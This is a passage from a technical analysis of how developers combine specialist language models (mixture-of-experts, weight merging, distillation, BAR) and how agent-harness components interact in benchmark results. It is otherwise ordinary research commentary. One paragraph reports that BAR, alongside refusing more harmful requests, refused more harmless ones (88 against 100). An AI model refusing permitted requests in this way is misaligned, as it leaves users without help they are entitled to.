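Developers join specialists in three main ways, which differ in how much of each specialist survives.

A mixture-of-experts model keeps some of their weights separate. In an ordinary transformer, the usual design for a language model, each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different parts of the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token (a word or part of a word) individually. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts. If *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* for input *x*, and *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight that the router gives it, the layer's output is

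Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*)*E*ᵢ(*x*).

The experts still share the attention blocks, the layer that reads tokens in, and the layer that predicts the next token. In most such models, as in the translation system that Drexler describes, the experts have no assigned subjects. In most layers of MiMo-V2-Flash, the router activates eight of 256 experts for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed formula applied to the token's ID number determines which experts are used in the first few layers of that model.

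Weight merging instead combines whole networks. If the specialists started from the same weights *θ*₀ and ended at *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on, the merged model has weights

*θ*₀ + Σ *λ*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀),

where *λ*ᵢ sets how much of specialist *i*'s change to include. With three specialists, setting every *λ*ᵢ to 1/3 gives the plain average. Choosing other values is called task arithmetic.

In distillation, a new model called the student learns to imitate the specialists, its teachers. The student does not need to contain any of their weights.

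| Method | Shared weights in the final model | Work needed after improving one specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of separately trained experts | Attention, input and output layers | Combine the shared layers again and retrain the router |
| Weight merging | All | Merge again, perhaps with new values of *λ*ᵢ |
| Distillation | All | Distil again |

Once specialists are merged or distilled into one model, nobody can take one out, so they are modules of the development process rather than of the finished system. Developers can still improve each specialist separately, but its benchmark score describes a model that users never receive.

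### Branch, adapt and route

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tested how far specialists can remain replaceable inside one network. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), started with a finished chat model of 7 billion parameters and added specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. It has four steps:

1. **Branch.** For each subject, make a model with two experts. One, the anchor, is a frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward networks. The other will learn the new subject.
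2. **Adapt.** Train each two-expert model separately. The mathematics and code specialists go through mid-training on a large body of text, then fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning. The other two need only fine-tuning.
3. **Merge.** Put the anchor and the four new experts into one model. Where the specialists' shared layers have come to differ, average them.
4. **Route.** Freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

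Complete separation would require freezing the shared layers throughout. Morrison and colleagues froze them during mid-training but found that this prevented later learning. When they froze the input and output layers, the tool-use specialist scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. When they let those layers change, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning required changes to the attention blocks too. Each specialist therefore ends up with its own version of some shared layers, and replacing one specialist changes the averaged layers that all of them use.

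Morrison and colleagues tested two upgrades. A new code specialist used newer data and added reinforcement learning, while a new mathematics specialist added reinforcement learning to the same earlier training. They replaced one specialist at a time and kept the other three:

| Upgrade | Specialist alone | Gain | Combined model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.7 → 50.4 | 20.7 | 33.4 → 49.9 | 16.5 |
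| Mathematics | 41.9 → 55.8 | 13.9 | 43.2 → 56.2 | 13.0 |

The combined model kept most of the gain that each specialist showed on its own. The code gain was smaller in the combined model mainly because, even with the old code specialist, that model already scored 3.7 points higher than the specialist alone. Its other experts probably supplied some of the ability the old specialist lacked, since the mathematics specialist is also better at code than the original chat model.

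Across both upgrades, the averages for the other categories hardly changed, moving by between −0.5 and +1.9 points. This is good evidence for approximate separability, because both new specialists had been trained with reinforcement learning, which altered the shared layers.

Those figures are less certain than they look, however, because Morrison and colleagues give two sets of detailed scores for the final model. On MBPP+, one of the two code benchmarks, it scores 50.8 in one set and 46.0 in the other. If we use the second set throughout to calculate the effects of the upgrades, the code gain is about 14.8 points instead of 16.5, and the new mathematics specialist lowers the code average by about 1.4 points instead of raising it by 0.3. Differences of a point or two may therefore be noise.

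Category averages can also hide larger changes. As the researchers added the code, tool-use and safety specialists, the average of the two mathematics benchmarks fell only from 57.9 to 56.2. The score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 75.8 to 80.8, but the score on MATH, which has harder competition problems, fell from 40.0 to 31.6.

### How BAR compares with retraining

The overall score is the average of seven categories, so a large gain in one can make up for losses in several others.

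| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 92.8 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 | 90.4 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 93.9 |
| Merging without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 42.6 | 78.5 |
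| Merging after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 9.1 |

BAR beat retraining without mid-training, but two of BAR's specialists had mid-training. Retraining with mid-training is the fairer comparison, and it scored 1.4 points higher than BAR, mostly because of code. BAR also had the advantage of size, with five feed-forward networks in every layer, while the retrained models have one.

Branch-Train-MiX, an earlier method, trains completely separate models and then combines them as experts. It did better than BAR in mathematics but much worse in code. Morrison and colleagues suggest that fully independent specialists can reach higher peak performance but combine less well.

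BAR's main advantage is that later changes take less compute. Suppose a developer adds ten subjects one at a time, and training on one subject takes one unit of compute. If she retrains on every subject each time, she uses 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. With BAR she uses somewhat more than 10, because each specialist trains alongside an anchor and the router needs a little training too. The saving disappears if she wants a better anchor, because she then has to retrain every specialist.

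BAR's specialists also do not work well one at a time. When the router could activate only one expert per token, the mathematics score was 12.2, about half that of the original chat model. Four active experts did nearly as well as five, but three scored lower overall than two (36.8 against 38.8). The model needs four experts to solve a mathematics problem, so the router is not simply sending each request to the right specialist.

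### Losses outside the specialist's subject

BAR's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, even though the anchor contained an exact copy of the chat model's feed-forward networks. Freezing a module evidently doesn't preserve its contribution if the layers around it and the router change. Retraining also lowered the chat score, but only by 5 to 6 points.

Another loss is hidden in the safety average, which includes a test of whether the model answers harmless requests. The original model scored 100 on this test, the model retrained without mid-training scored 98.8, and BAR scored 88. BAR refused far more harmful requests than the original model, but it also refused more harmless ones.

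Without precautions, the specialists would have done more damage. Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each on data from its own subject only, and another on a mixture that included general data:

| Specialist | Own subject, narrow data | Own subject, mixed data | Chat, narrow data | Chat, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.6 | 41.9 | 15.7 | 40.9 |
| Code | 50.0 | 49.3 | 26.4 | 40.1 |
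| Tool use | 44.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 39.3 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 | 19.8 | 38.1 |

Part of this loss may have occurred because some of the new experts never learned to chat, rather than because they forgot how. They started from a version of the model that had not yet learned to do so.

Keeping whichever version of each specialist scored higher on its own benchmark would have led to the wrong choice in two of the four subjects. The narrow code and safety specialists scored 0.7 and 2.3 points higher in their own subjects but were 14 and 18 points worse at chat. To avoid this, a developer has to test each specialist on abilities it is not supposed to improve.

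The 19 benchmarks also do not test whether specialists can work together. Each belongs to a single category, and none is described as needing several specialists for one task. The question about Norway's population density, by contrast, would need search, calculation and writing. BAR's results show that specialists can coexist in one network with limited damage to one another, which is easier than working together on a request. The overall score is an average over separate categories, so gains in mathematics and code raise it whether or not the specialists can cooperate.

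### Averaging whole networks

Merging after mid-training produced a nearly useless model, with an overall score of 6.5. Morrison and colleagues suspect that mid-training had moved the specialists' weights too far apart. To see why distance matters, suppose a network with only two weights multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and the right answer is four times the input.

| First specialist | Second specialist | Average weights | Average network multiplies by |
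|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1.6) | (1.6, 2.5) | (2.05, 2.05) | 4.2 |
| (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (2.5, 2.5) | 6.25 |

All four specialists are perfect, because each one's two weights multiply to 4. The average is nearly right when the specialists are close together and badly wrong when they are far apart. Now suppose that the distant pair both started from (2, 2), and that the developer adds their full changes to that starting point instead of averaging. The result is (3, 3), a model that multiplies its input by 9. Each specialist's changes were harmless alone, but its change to one weight was right only if the other weight kept the value that specialist had given it.

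Merging works better when specialists remain close to a common starting point. Ma and colleagues measure how much of the specialists' gain a combined model keeps. If *s*₀ is the starting model's score in a subject, *s*ₜ the specialist's and *s* the combined model's, the share is

(*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*ₜ − *s*₀).

They average this share over mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Gao and colleagues calculate a similar share from the overall scores of a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, with code in place of software engineering.

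| Method | Share of gain kept, Ma and colleagues | Share of gain kept, Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of weights | 33% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 88% | 49% |
| Basic distillation | 94% | 36% |
| Distillation with corrected training weights | – | 83% |

The plain average of three specialists includes one third of each one's change in weights. If scores rose in proportion to that change, and the changes did not interfere with each other, the merged model would keep a third of the gain. The results of both studies are close to this, although the share kept in individual subjects ranged from about a quarter to a half. Much of the loss from plain averaging may be dilution, which larger values of *λ*ᵢ can reduce. Developers have to test the merged model to find good values, because the specialists' own scores are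 not enough.

Some companies also merge models at earlier stages. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere trained several versions of a code specialist from different random seeds and averaged the best ones, typically two or three. Reinforcement learning was more stable when it started from a merged model than from an individual one. Cohere's multilingual specialist learned from the best answers produced by any of the company's specialists. Sharing answers helps the specialists improve but makes them less independent, since a fault in one can enter another's training data.

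### Teaching one model to imitate many

Distillation has recently become a common way to join specialists. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, quotes the developers as saying that the model learned from data distilled from specialists and then went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers, and it trained different specialists for different amounts of reasoning effort. *Micius-Flash* (2026) combines four specialists in a similar way, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as related cases.

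In the usual procedure, the student first writes its own answer to a request. The developers' software sends the answer to the teacher for that subject, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the text. If the student gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the teacher gives it *q*(*v*), training reduces

Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)).

Suppose the student assigns two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is then about 0.51, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

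The student gets this feedback on its own text, including its mistakes. If it only studied the teachers' answers, it might never learn how to continue after an error a teacher would not have made. Ma and colleagues found that a student trained on the specialists' written answers slightly exceeded the specialist's gain in following instructions but kept only 65% of the gain in software engineering.

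With distillation on the student's own answers, most of the specialists' ability survived:

| Benchmark | Before | Specialist | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.8 | 51.5 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 54.5 | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 42.7 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 84.2 | 95.5 | 93.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 35.8 | 51.2 | 50.4 |

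Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the two differences in mathematics may be due to chance. The other losses are less than two points, after gains of up to 36 points.

### Why a specialist's gain can go missing

Gao and colleagues used much the same procedure, but their first combined model kept only 36% of the specialists' gain. The starting model's average score was 25.67. Choosing the correct specialist for every request raised it to 32.35, while the first combined model scored 28.05. The worst result was in following instructions.

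They first suspected that the specialist teachers were giving contradictory training signals, so they had all three score the same text. The teachers disagreed strongly on only 0.62% of tokens, meaning that one teacher assigned the token at least 2.7 times the probability that another did. Removing the most disputed tokens from training lowered the overall score by 0.5 to 0.75 points. By this measure, at least, conflict between the specialists was not the main problem.

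The main problem was the length of the answers. The training procedure gave every token equal weight. If subject *d* has *n*_d requests with answers of average length *L*_d, its share of the training is

*n*_d*L*_d / Σ*n*ⱼ*L*ⱼ.

Mathematics and code answers averaged about 10,500 tokens, while answers to instruction-following requests averaged 409. As a result, instruction following accounted for only 0.99% of the tokens, although it made up 20.3% of the requests.

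Gao and colleagues gave each subject equal weight, then shifted weight towards the subjects in which the student still differed most from its teacher. They also updated the feedback more often as the student changed. The overall score rose to 31.24, which recovered 83% of the specialists' gain. The instruction-following score rose from 43.6 to 49.6, while the specialist scored 51.1. Ma and colleagues' version of the procedure divides each answer's total by its length, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. This may help explain why they lost so little from the start.

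One specialist can affect another through the length of answers, even when the two don't conflict. If a better mathematics specialist led the student to write answers twice as long, and every token had equal weight, instruction following's share of the training would fall from 1% to 0.66%. The student could then get worse at following instructions even though the instruction-following specialist and its benchmark score had not changed.

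*Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way the training can be misdirected. A student may differ from its teacher because it has learned an equally good or better way to do the task. The method therefore adjusts the strength of the teaching according to how well the student and teacher each perform, and increases it again if the student gets worse.

### Recorded frontiers and the finished model

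The losses can be larger in some parts of a commercial system. Xiaomi compared its 309-billion-parameter model, MiMo-V2-Flash, with the best available teacher on each of 12 benchmarks. It matched or beat the teacher on eight and did worse on four. The largest gain was 4.1 points, on a set of hard chat requests.

The largest loss was on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. The student began at 42.5, its specialist teacher scored 51.7 and the final model scored 45.4, so it kept less than a third of the specialist's gain. In creative writing, where the student's earlier version served as the teacher, the score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. These two results contradict the developers' claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains". In a later comparison for the same model, Ma and colleagues included only specialists trained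 with reinforcement learning. They left out both benchmarks and reported no loss greater than 2.2 points.

A ratchet on the search specialist would have recorded a best score of 51.7 on BrowseComp, but the combined model that users received scored 45.4. Developers who join specialists this way need to keep separate records for the combined model and update all of them after every distillation run.

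They also can't freely replace one specialist with a better one from elsewhere. Ma and colleagues found that stable training depended on the teachers and the student starting from the same model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures this compatibility by how many of the most likely next tokens the student and teacher share. When the overlap is low, the student has difficulty learning from the teacher. A new starting model may therefore require new specialists, as a new anchor does in BAR.

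Distillation also gives the student little direct training in combining its skills. In Solar Open 2 and Micius-Flash, only one teacher gives feedback on each answer. If the question about Norway went to the calculation teacher, that teacher would also provide the feedback on how the student searched for the figures and worded the reply. The student might still learn to combine the skills, since one network holds them all, but the specialists' separate benchmarks would not measure whether it had.

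## Tools, memory and workflows built around a fixed model

Developers can avoid the problem of shared weights by leaving the model unchanged and improving only its harness. A new memory module cannot overwrite what the model learned in training, and developers can remove it by deleting a file. The gains can also be large. On the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of 19.4 points between the best and worst harness around the same model, compared with 22.8 points between different Claude models in the same harness.

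Harness modules still depend on one another. They add text to the same context, which is everything the model reads before its next step, and they share a budget of steps and time. Yang and colleagues, whose ScholarEvolve program rewrites harness modules, note that retrieving a longer skill (a stored procedure for some kind of task) changes what the context module has to preserve. Developers can change harness modules separately, but it is less clear that the gains will hold when the changes are combined.

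### Measuring an interaction

Let *S*(0) be the system's score before any change, *S*(A) and *S*(B) its scores with only change A or only change B, and *S*(AB) its score with both. The interaction between the changes is

*I* = *S*(AB) − *S*(A) − *S*(B) + *S*(0).

If *I* is zero, the two gains add up. In the Norway system, a new search specialist raised the score from 70 to 76, and a new writing specialist raised it from 70 to 75. Together they reached only 76 because they fixed the same failures, so the interaction is 76 − 76 − 75 + 70 = −5. The specialists designed for full documents scored 62 and 66 separately and 85 together, so their interaction is 85 − 62 − 66 + 70 = 27.

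The same formula can be written as

*I* = [*S*(AB) − *S*(B)] − [*S*(A) − *S*(0)].

The first bracket is what A adds to a system that already has B, and the second is what A adds without B. If a developer tests A on the original system and assumes it will add as much after B is installed, the estimate will be off by exactly *I*.

Two changes can have a negative interaction without interfering with each other, because they may fix some of the same failures. Suppose the system fails on a share *f* of tasks, A fixes a share *a* of those failures, B independently fixes a share *b*, and neither breaks anything. Then *I* = −*f* × *a* × *b*. If the system fails on 30% of tasks and each change fixes a third of the failures, either change alone raises the score from 70 to 80, but both together raise it to 86.7 rather than 90.

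Interactions are also harder to measure than gains. If every score has an independent error with variance *e*², the error in a gain has variance 2*e*² because a gain compares two scores, and the error in an interaction has variance 4*e*² because an interaction combines four. To measure an interaction as precisely as a gain, a developer needs twice as many runs of each version, and with four versions instead of two, she needs four times as many runs in total.

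### Every combination of five components

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a short block of instructions in the prompt. For example, the planning block told the model to decide what information it still needed before acting, and the reflection block told it to check after each step whether it was getting closer to an answer. The main test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one.

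With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the agent did best with tools alone. Over ten repetitions with different random seeds, it averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, and it scored higher with tools alone in eight of the ten. Liu also tried nine ways of combining tools with some of the other components. All nine averaged lower than tools alone, though four of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

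A larger model changed the pattern. These scores come from a single run of each combination:

| Components | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.372 |

Reflection made the small model worse at using its tools and the large model better. The interaction between tools and reflection is 0.212 − 0.284 − 0.050 + 0.047 = −0.075 for the small model and 0.441 − 0.369 − 0.079 + 0.101 = +0.094 for the large one. Liu also tried eight combinations with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger commercial model. All eight scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components made almost no difference.

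These results are limited evidence about how the components interact. Only the 8B model's HotpotQA results use ten seeds, and they show that a single run can be misleading. Tools alone scored 0.284 in the first run but 0.233 on average, and the loss from adding reflection was 0.072 in the first run but 0.040 on average. At 70B, the difference between the best combination and all five components was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

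Liu draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. For the 8B model, a statistical model that adds up one fixed effect per component explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores, and it predicts left-out scores better than one with an extra term for every pair. This suggests that developers can judge components independently. But Liu also warns against adding components one at a time, because the same component can raise the score of one agent and lower that of another. Structured reasoning lowered the score of an agent with tools from 0.284 to 0.217, but raised the score of an agent with planning, tools and reflection from 0.160 to 0.254.

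Breaking down the variance that the additive model explains resolves much of the disagreement. Agents with tools averaged 0.204 and agents without them 0.043, a difference that accounts for about 86% of the variance. Some of this difference is an artefact, since the tools block also contained the command for submitting an answer. The separate effects of the other four components explain only about two fifths of the remaining variance. The additive model is therefore good at predicting that an agent needs tools, but much weaker at predicting which components to add to them.

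The warning about adding components one at a time also has less support than it seems. Liu reports that on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, a developer who started with tools would stop there with a score of 0.22, because every single addition made the agent worse. But in Liu's own results, adding reflection raised the score to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 0.43, the best of all 32 combinations. On HotpotQA, choosing the best single addition at each step leads to the highest score with both Llama models. A developer who tried the additions in an unlucky order could still get stuck at a local peak, but the one at 0.271 (tools, structured reasoning and reflection) is only slightly below the best score.

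Other work confirms that a component's value depends on the model and the task. Hu and colleagues found that a complex harness helped weak models most on software repairs, but on more open-ended tasks, such as generating a whole program, only the stronger models could make good use of it. When they added five components to a minimal harness for program generation, the score rose by 7.37 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 6.21 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though some of the components, such as one that compressed the agent's history, could lower it.

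### Gains that overlap

A coding agent can also rewrite a harness, as in Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Their method, AHE, started with a harness whose only tool was a command line. After each round of tests, one agent analysed the failures and another edited the harness, both using the same language model as the agent being tested. Ten rounds raised the share of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks completed from 69.7% to 77.0%. To find out where the gain came from, Lin and colleagues then put one new component at a time into the original harness. (Middleware here is code that runs between the model's steps, such as a check that the agent must pass before it finishes.)

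| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| New middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| New system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

Separately, the new memory, tools and middleware raised the agent's score by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points. These gains sum to 11.1 points, but the full system gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, middleware and system prompt all push the agent to verify its work before finishing, so together they make it use up its limited steps on repeated checks. On the hard tasks, where the step limit matters most, the agent with only the new memory did better than the full system.

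However, comparing 11.1 with 7.3 exaggerates the interference, because the full system also contains the new system prompt, which lost 2.3 points on its own. With this loss included, the separate effects sum to 8.8 points. Allowing for failures that more than one component fixes lowers the expected gain to about 8.3 points. The full system falls short of that by one point, or about one task out of 89.

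A difference of one task is well within the noise. The single-component scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests the agent attempted each task only once. When Wang and colleagues ran other agents through the same 89 tasks eight times, the standard deviation between runs was between 1.7 and 4.8 points. The memory-only agent's advantage on hard tasks is three tasks, 19 against 16. The explanation about repeated checks is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

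ScholarEvolve shows the overlap more clearly. With the language model Qwen3.5-27B, each of its five new modules raised the completion rate on the 57 selection tasks:

| Harness | Tasks completed | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8% | 1.0 |
| New tool interface only | 72.5% | 5.4 |
| New context management only | 74.9% | 2.7 |
| New skills only | 73.7% | 7.0 |
| New memory only | 81.3% | 1.0 |
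| New workflow only | 77.2% | 6.3 |
| All five | 84.8% | 1.0 |

The separate gains sum to 40.6 points, which would bring the completion rate to an impossible 108.4%. If the modules fixed failures independently, the rate would be about 93%. The actual rate was 84.8%, only 3.5 points above the rate with the new memory alone. Part of the shortfall may come from luck in the separate scores, because the search favoured versions that had scored well.

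Whether combined improvements gain more or less than the sum of their separate effects can depend on how success is measured. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios with three variants each, and Yang and colleagues also report the share of scenarios in which the agent completes all three. With GPT-5.4-mini, new skills, memory and workflow modules raised the task rate by 2.9, 6.4 and 6.4 points separately and by 11.1 together, less than the sum of 15.7. On the scenario rate, their effects were +5.3, −1.7 and +0.1 separately but +12.3 together, more than the sum of 3.7. A developer who chose modules by scenario rate would have rejected the new memory, even though it raised the task rate. The exact figures are unreliable, since there were only 19 scenarios and standard deviations reached about 11 points. However, when a measure requires several successes, improvements made together do tend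 to gain more than the sum of their separate effects, as in a series system.

### A lower-scoring module in a better combination

ScholarEvolve compared two versions of the skills module when choosing the five modules for Qwen. The version that scored higher on its own (75.4% versus 73.7%) gave a lower completion rate with the other four modules in place (80.7% versus 84.8%). Yang and colleagues conclude that separate scores do not identify the best combination.

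The example is weaker than its figures suggest. Over three runs of 57 tasks, the difference between 75.4% and 73.7% is three attempts out of 171. The lower-scoring skills module had a standard deviation of 7 points between runs, which gives its average a standard error of about 4 points. The experiment therefore can't show which module was better alone. The difference between the combinations is larger, at seven attempts, but the search had looked for the best combination on these same 57 tasks, and the winning combination has no result on new ones. The harness that Yang and colleagues ran on the AppWorld test sets used a different skills module, so its gains of 12.4 and 14.0 points came from a slightly different system than the one that gained 17.0 points in selection.

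The example does show that separate rankings are little help in choosing between close candidates. ScholarEvolve's search takes this into account. Each of the five modules can keep its old version or use one of four new ones, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible harnesses. The program predicts each harness's gain by adding up the separate gains of its modules, then runs only the most promising combinations and chooses between them by their actual scores. This finds bad interactions among the combinations it runs, but it will probably miss a good interaction between modules that do badly alone, because adding up their separate gains ranks the combination near the bottom.

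### Changes that only work together

Such modules may be common where one module uses another's output. In *NavRSI* (Dai, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a language model steers a robot through a building by following written directions, and a second model studies the failures and rewrites the harness. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the navigator, the new harness raised the success rate from 58.7% to 68.0%. When the robot is about to stop, one module turns it around to take new pictures, another prompts the model to compare the place with similar ones along the route, and a third makes the model reason harder during that comparison.

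The extra reasoning is useless without a comparison to apply it to, and the comparison module has less to compare if there are no new pictures. A developer who tested the three modules separately might therefore keep none of them. Dai and colleagues report that their modules are complementary. Their search can find groups of modules that work together because the second model may change several parts of the harness at once, and the program keeps the complete harness with the highest score so far rather than judging each module separately.

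The best measurements of this effect come from Wang and colleagues. They took eight agents that automatic methods had improved and isolated two components of the changes in each, which we can call A and B. They then ran the original agent, the agent with each component alone and the complete improved agent eight times on every task. One benchmark consists of customer-service tasks at a bank and the other is Terminal-Bench 2. If A and B account for all the changes in each agent, the interactions are:

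| Tasks, harness and method | Original | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE, AHE | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.0 |
| Banking, MiniSWE, HyperAgents | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 | −6.4 |
| Banking, Codex, AHE | 30.3 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 | +2.1 |
| Banking, Codex, HyperAgents | 30.3 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | −6.5 |
| Terminal, MiniSWE, AHE | 65.9 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 70.2 | −0.7 |
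| Terminal, MiniSWE, GEPA | 65.9 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 68.5 | +3.1 |
| Terminal, Codex, AHE | 69.9 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 72.1 | +1.9 |
| Terminal, Codex, HyperAgents | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 | +5.4 |

Each interaction has a standard error of roughly 2 to 2.5 points, estimated from the variation between runs. Two of the four interactions on the banking tasks are therefore clearly negative, the last one on the terminal tasks is probably positive, and the rest could be zero.

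In the two negative cases, either component alone provides nearly the whole gain, and adding the other contributes nothing. In the last row, by contrast, each component made the agent worse when it was the only change, A by 0.8 points and B by 1.9. But removing A from the complete agent would lower its score by 4.6 points, and removing B by 3.5.

Suppose a developer uses a ratchet, testing A and B separately on the original agent and installing whichever ones raise its score. By these figures, she ends up with the best of the four versions in only two of the eight cases. In the last row she rejects both components and gains nothing. In the second row she installs both and gets 32.6%, when A alone would have given her 34.4%. On average she gains 3.5 points, while choosing the best version every time would gain 4.6. The true loss is probably smaller than 1.1 points, since the highest of four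 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

She would do better to test each change on the latest version and to retry the changes she had rejected. If she started with A, she would reach the highest-scoring version in seven of the eight cases. In the third row, for example, she would reject A, install B, and then find that A now helps. She would miss the highest-scoring version only in the last row, where neither component helps without the other. So most of the loss in these eight cases comes from testing changes separately on an old version, and little comes from requiring every change to raise the score. However, all eight agents were selected by a search among complete agents, so changes that fit together badly may be rarer in this sample than among changes in general.

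Wang and colleagues also gave the original agents a generic reminder to check their tools and verify their results. It hardly affected MiniSWE, but Codex's success rate fell by 1.7 points on the banking tasks and by 4.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a harm few developers would expect. Fifteen of the 16 specific components in the table did better than the corresponding reminder.

### Tasks gained and tasks lost

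The full study by Wang and colleagues covers 16 improved agents, one for each combination of four methods, two harnesses and two benchmarks. They count a task as covered if the agent completes it at least once in eight attempts. Every improved agent covered some tasks that the original had not, and every one lost some that the original had covered:

| Method | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Terminal, MiniSWE | Terminal, Codex |
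|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +15, −4 | +12, −6 | +4, −3 | +5, −4 |
| HyperAgents | +13, −10 | +11, −2 | +3, −4 | +2, −5 |
| A-Evolve | +7, −6 | +9, −8 | +2, −2 | +1, −3 |
| GEPA | +10, −6 | +6, −9 | +4, −2 | +2, −5 |

In total, the 16 agents gained 106 tasks and lost 79 that the original agents could do. The average success rate rose for 11 agents and coverage rose for ten, but only eight improved on both. HyperAgents with MiniSWE gained 5.2 points on the banking tasks but lost ten tasks.

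Some of this turnover is due to chance. Suppose both versions of an agent have a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt. Each then has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so there is a 25% chance that the task counts as lost and a 25% chance that it counts as gained, even though neither version is better at it. Comparing the original agent with a second set of its own runs would show how much turnover to expect from chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, though. When Yang and colleagues ran their Qwen agent three times on each of 585 test tasks, the new harness succeeded more often on 221 tasks and less often on 57. Chance alone would make these two numbers about equal, so most of the gains must be real, but the 57 losses could still be largely due to chance.

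Wang and colleagues read the records of 22 cases in which an improved agent succeeded much more or much less often on a task than before. Changes in how well the agents preserved files and did things in the right order explained seven increases in success and one decrease. Changes in how well they matched exact details, such as dates and the conditions of a bank product, explained four decreases and one increase.

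A developer would benefit from knowing in advance which tasks a change will break. In AHE, the model that edits the harness must predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it will break. Lin and colleagues found that the predictions included 51% of the tasks that were later fixed, compared with about 11% for random guesses, but only 11% of the tasks that later broke, compared with about 5% for random guesses. The model was much better at predicting what its edits would fix than what they would break.

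### Other tasks and other models

Gains on a benchmark may also depend on the tasks and the model that guided the search. On tasks that Wang and colleagues withheld from the search, average success rose for ten of the 16 agents. On entirely different benchmarks, average success and coverage sometimes moved in opposite directions. On the DeepSWE benchmark, average success fell for the four coding agents built on MiniSWE, but most of them covered more tasks than the original agent did. Across both harnesses, coverage of DeepSWE rose for seven of the eight coding agents. For agents improved on banking tasks, coverage of a related customer-service benchmark fell for seven of eight, although average success rose for all four that used MiniSWE.

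The agents trained on banking tasks tended to become more consistent on a narrower range of related tasks, while the coding agents could do a wider range of tasks but less consistently. The pattern is weak for the banking-trained agents, because most of the changes in coverage on the customer-service benchmark were one point or less.

AHE's harness barely improved results on SWE-bench Verified, raising the success rate from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500. On Terminal-Bench 2, its gains carried over to other models. Lin and colleagues developed the harness with GPT-5.4 at the high reasoning setting, where it added 7.3 points. It added 2.3 points at the same model's medium and extra-high settings, and 10.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers suggest that the harness's time limits suited the high setting, since an agent that thinks for longer runs out of time more often.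 The gain from a harness module therefore depends on the model and its setting, and developers need to measure it again when they change either.

### Which version to build on

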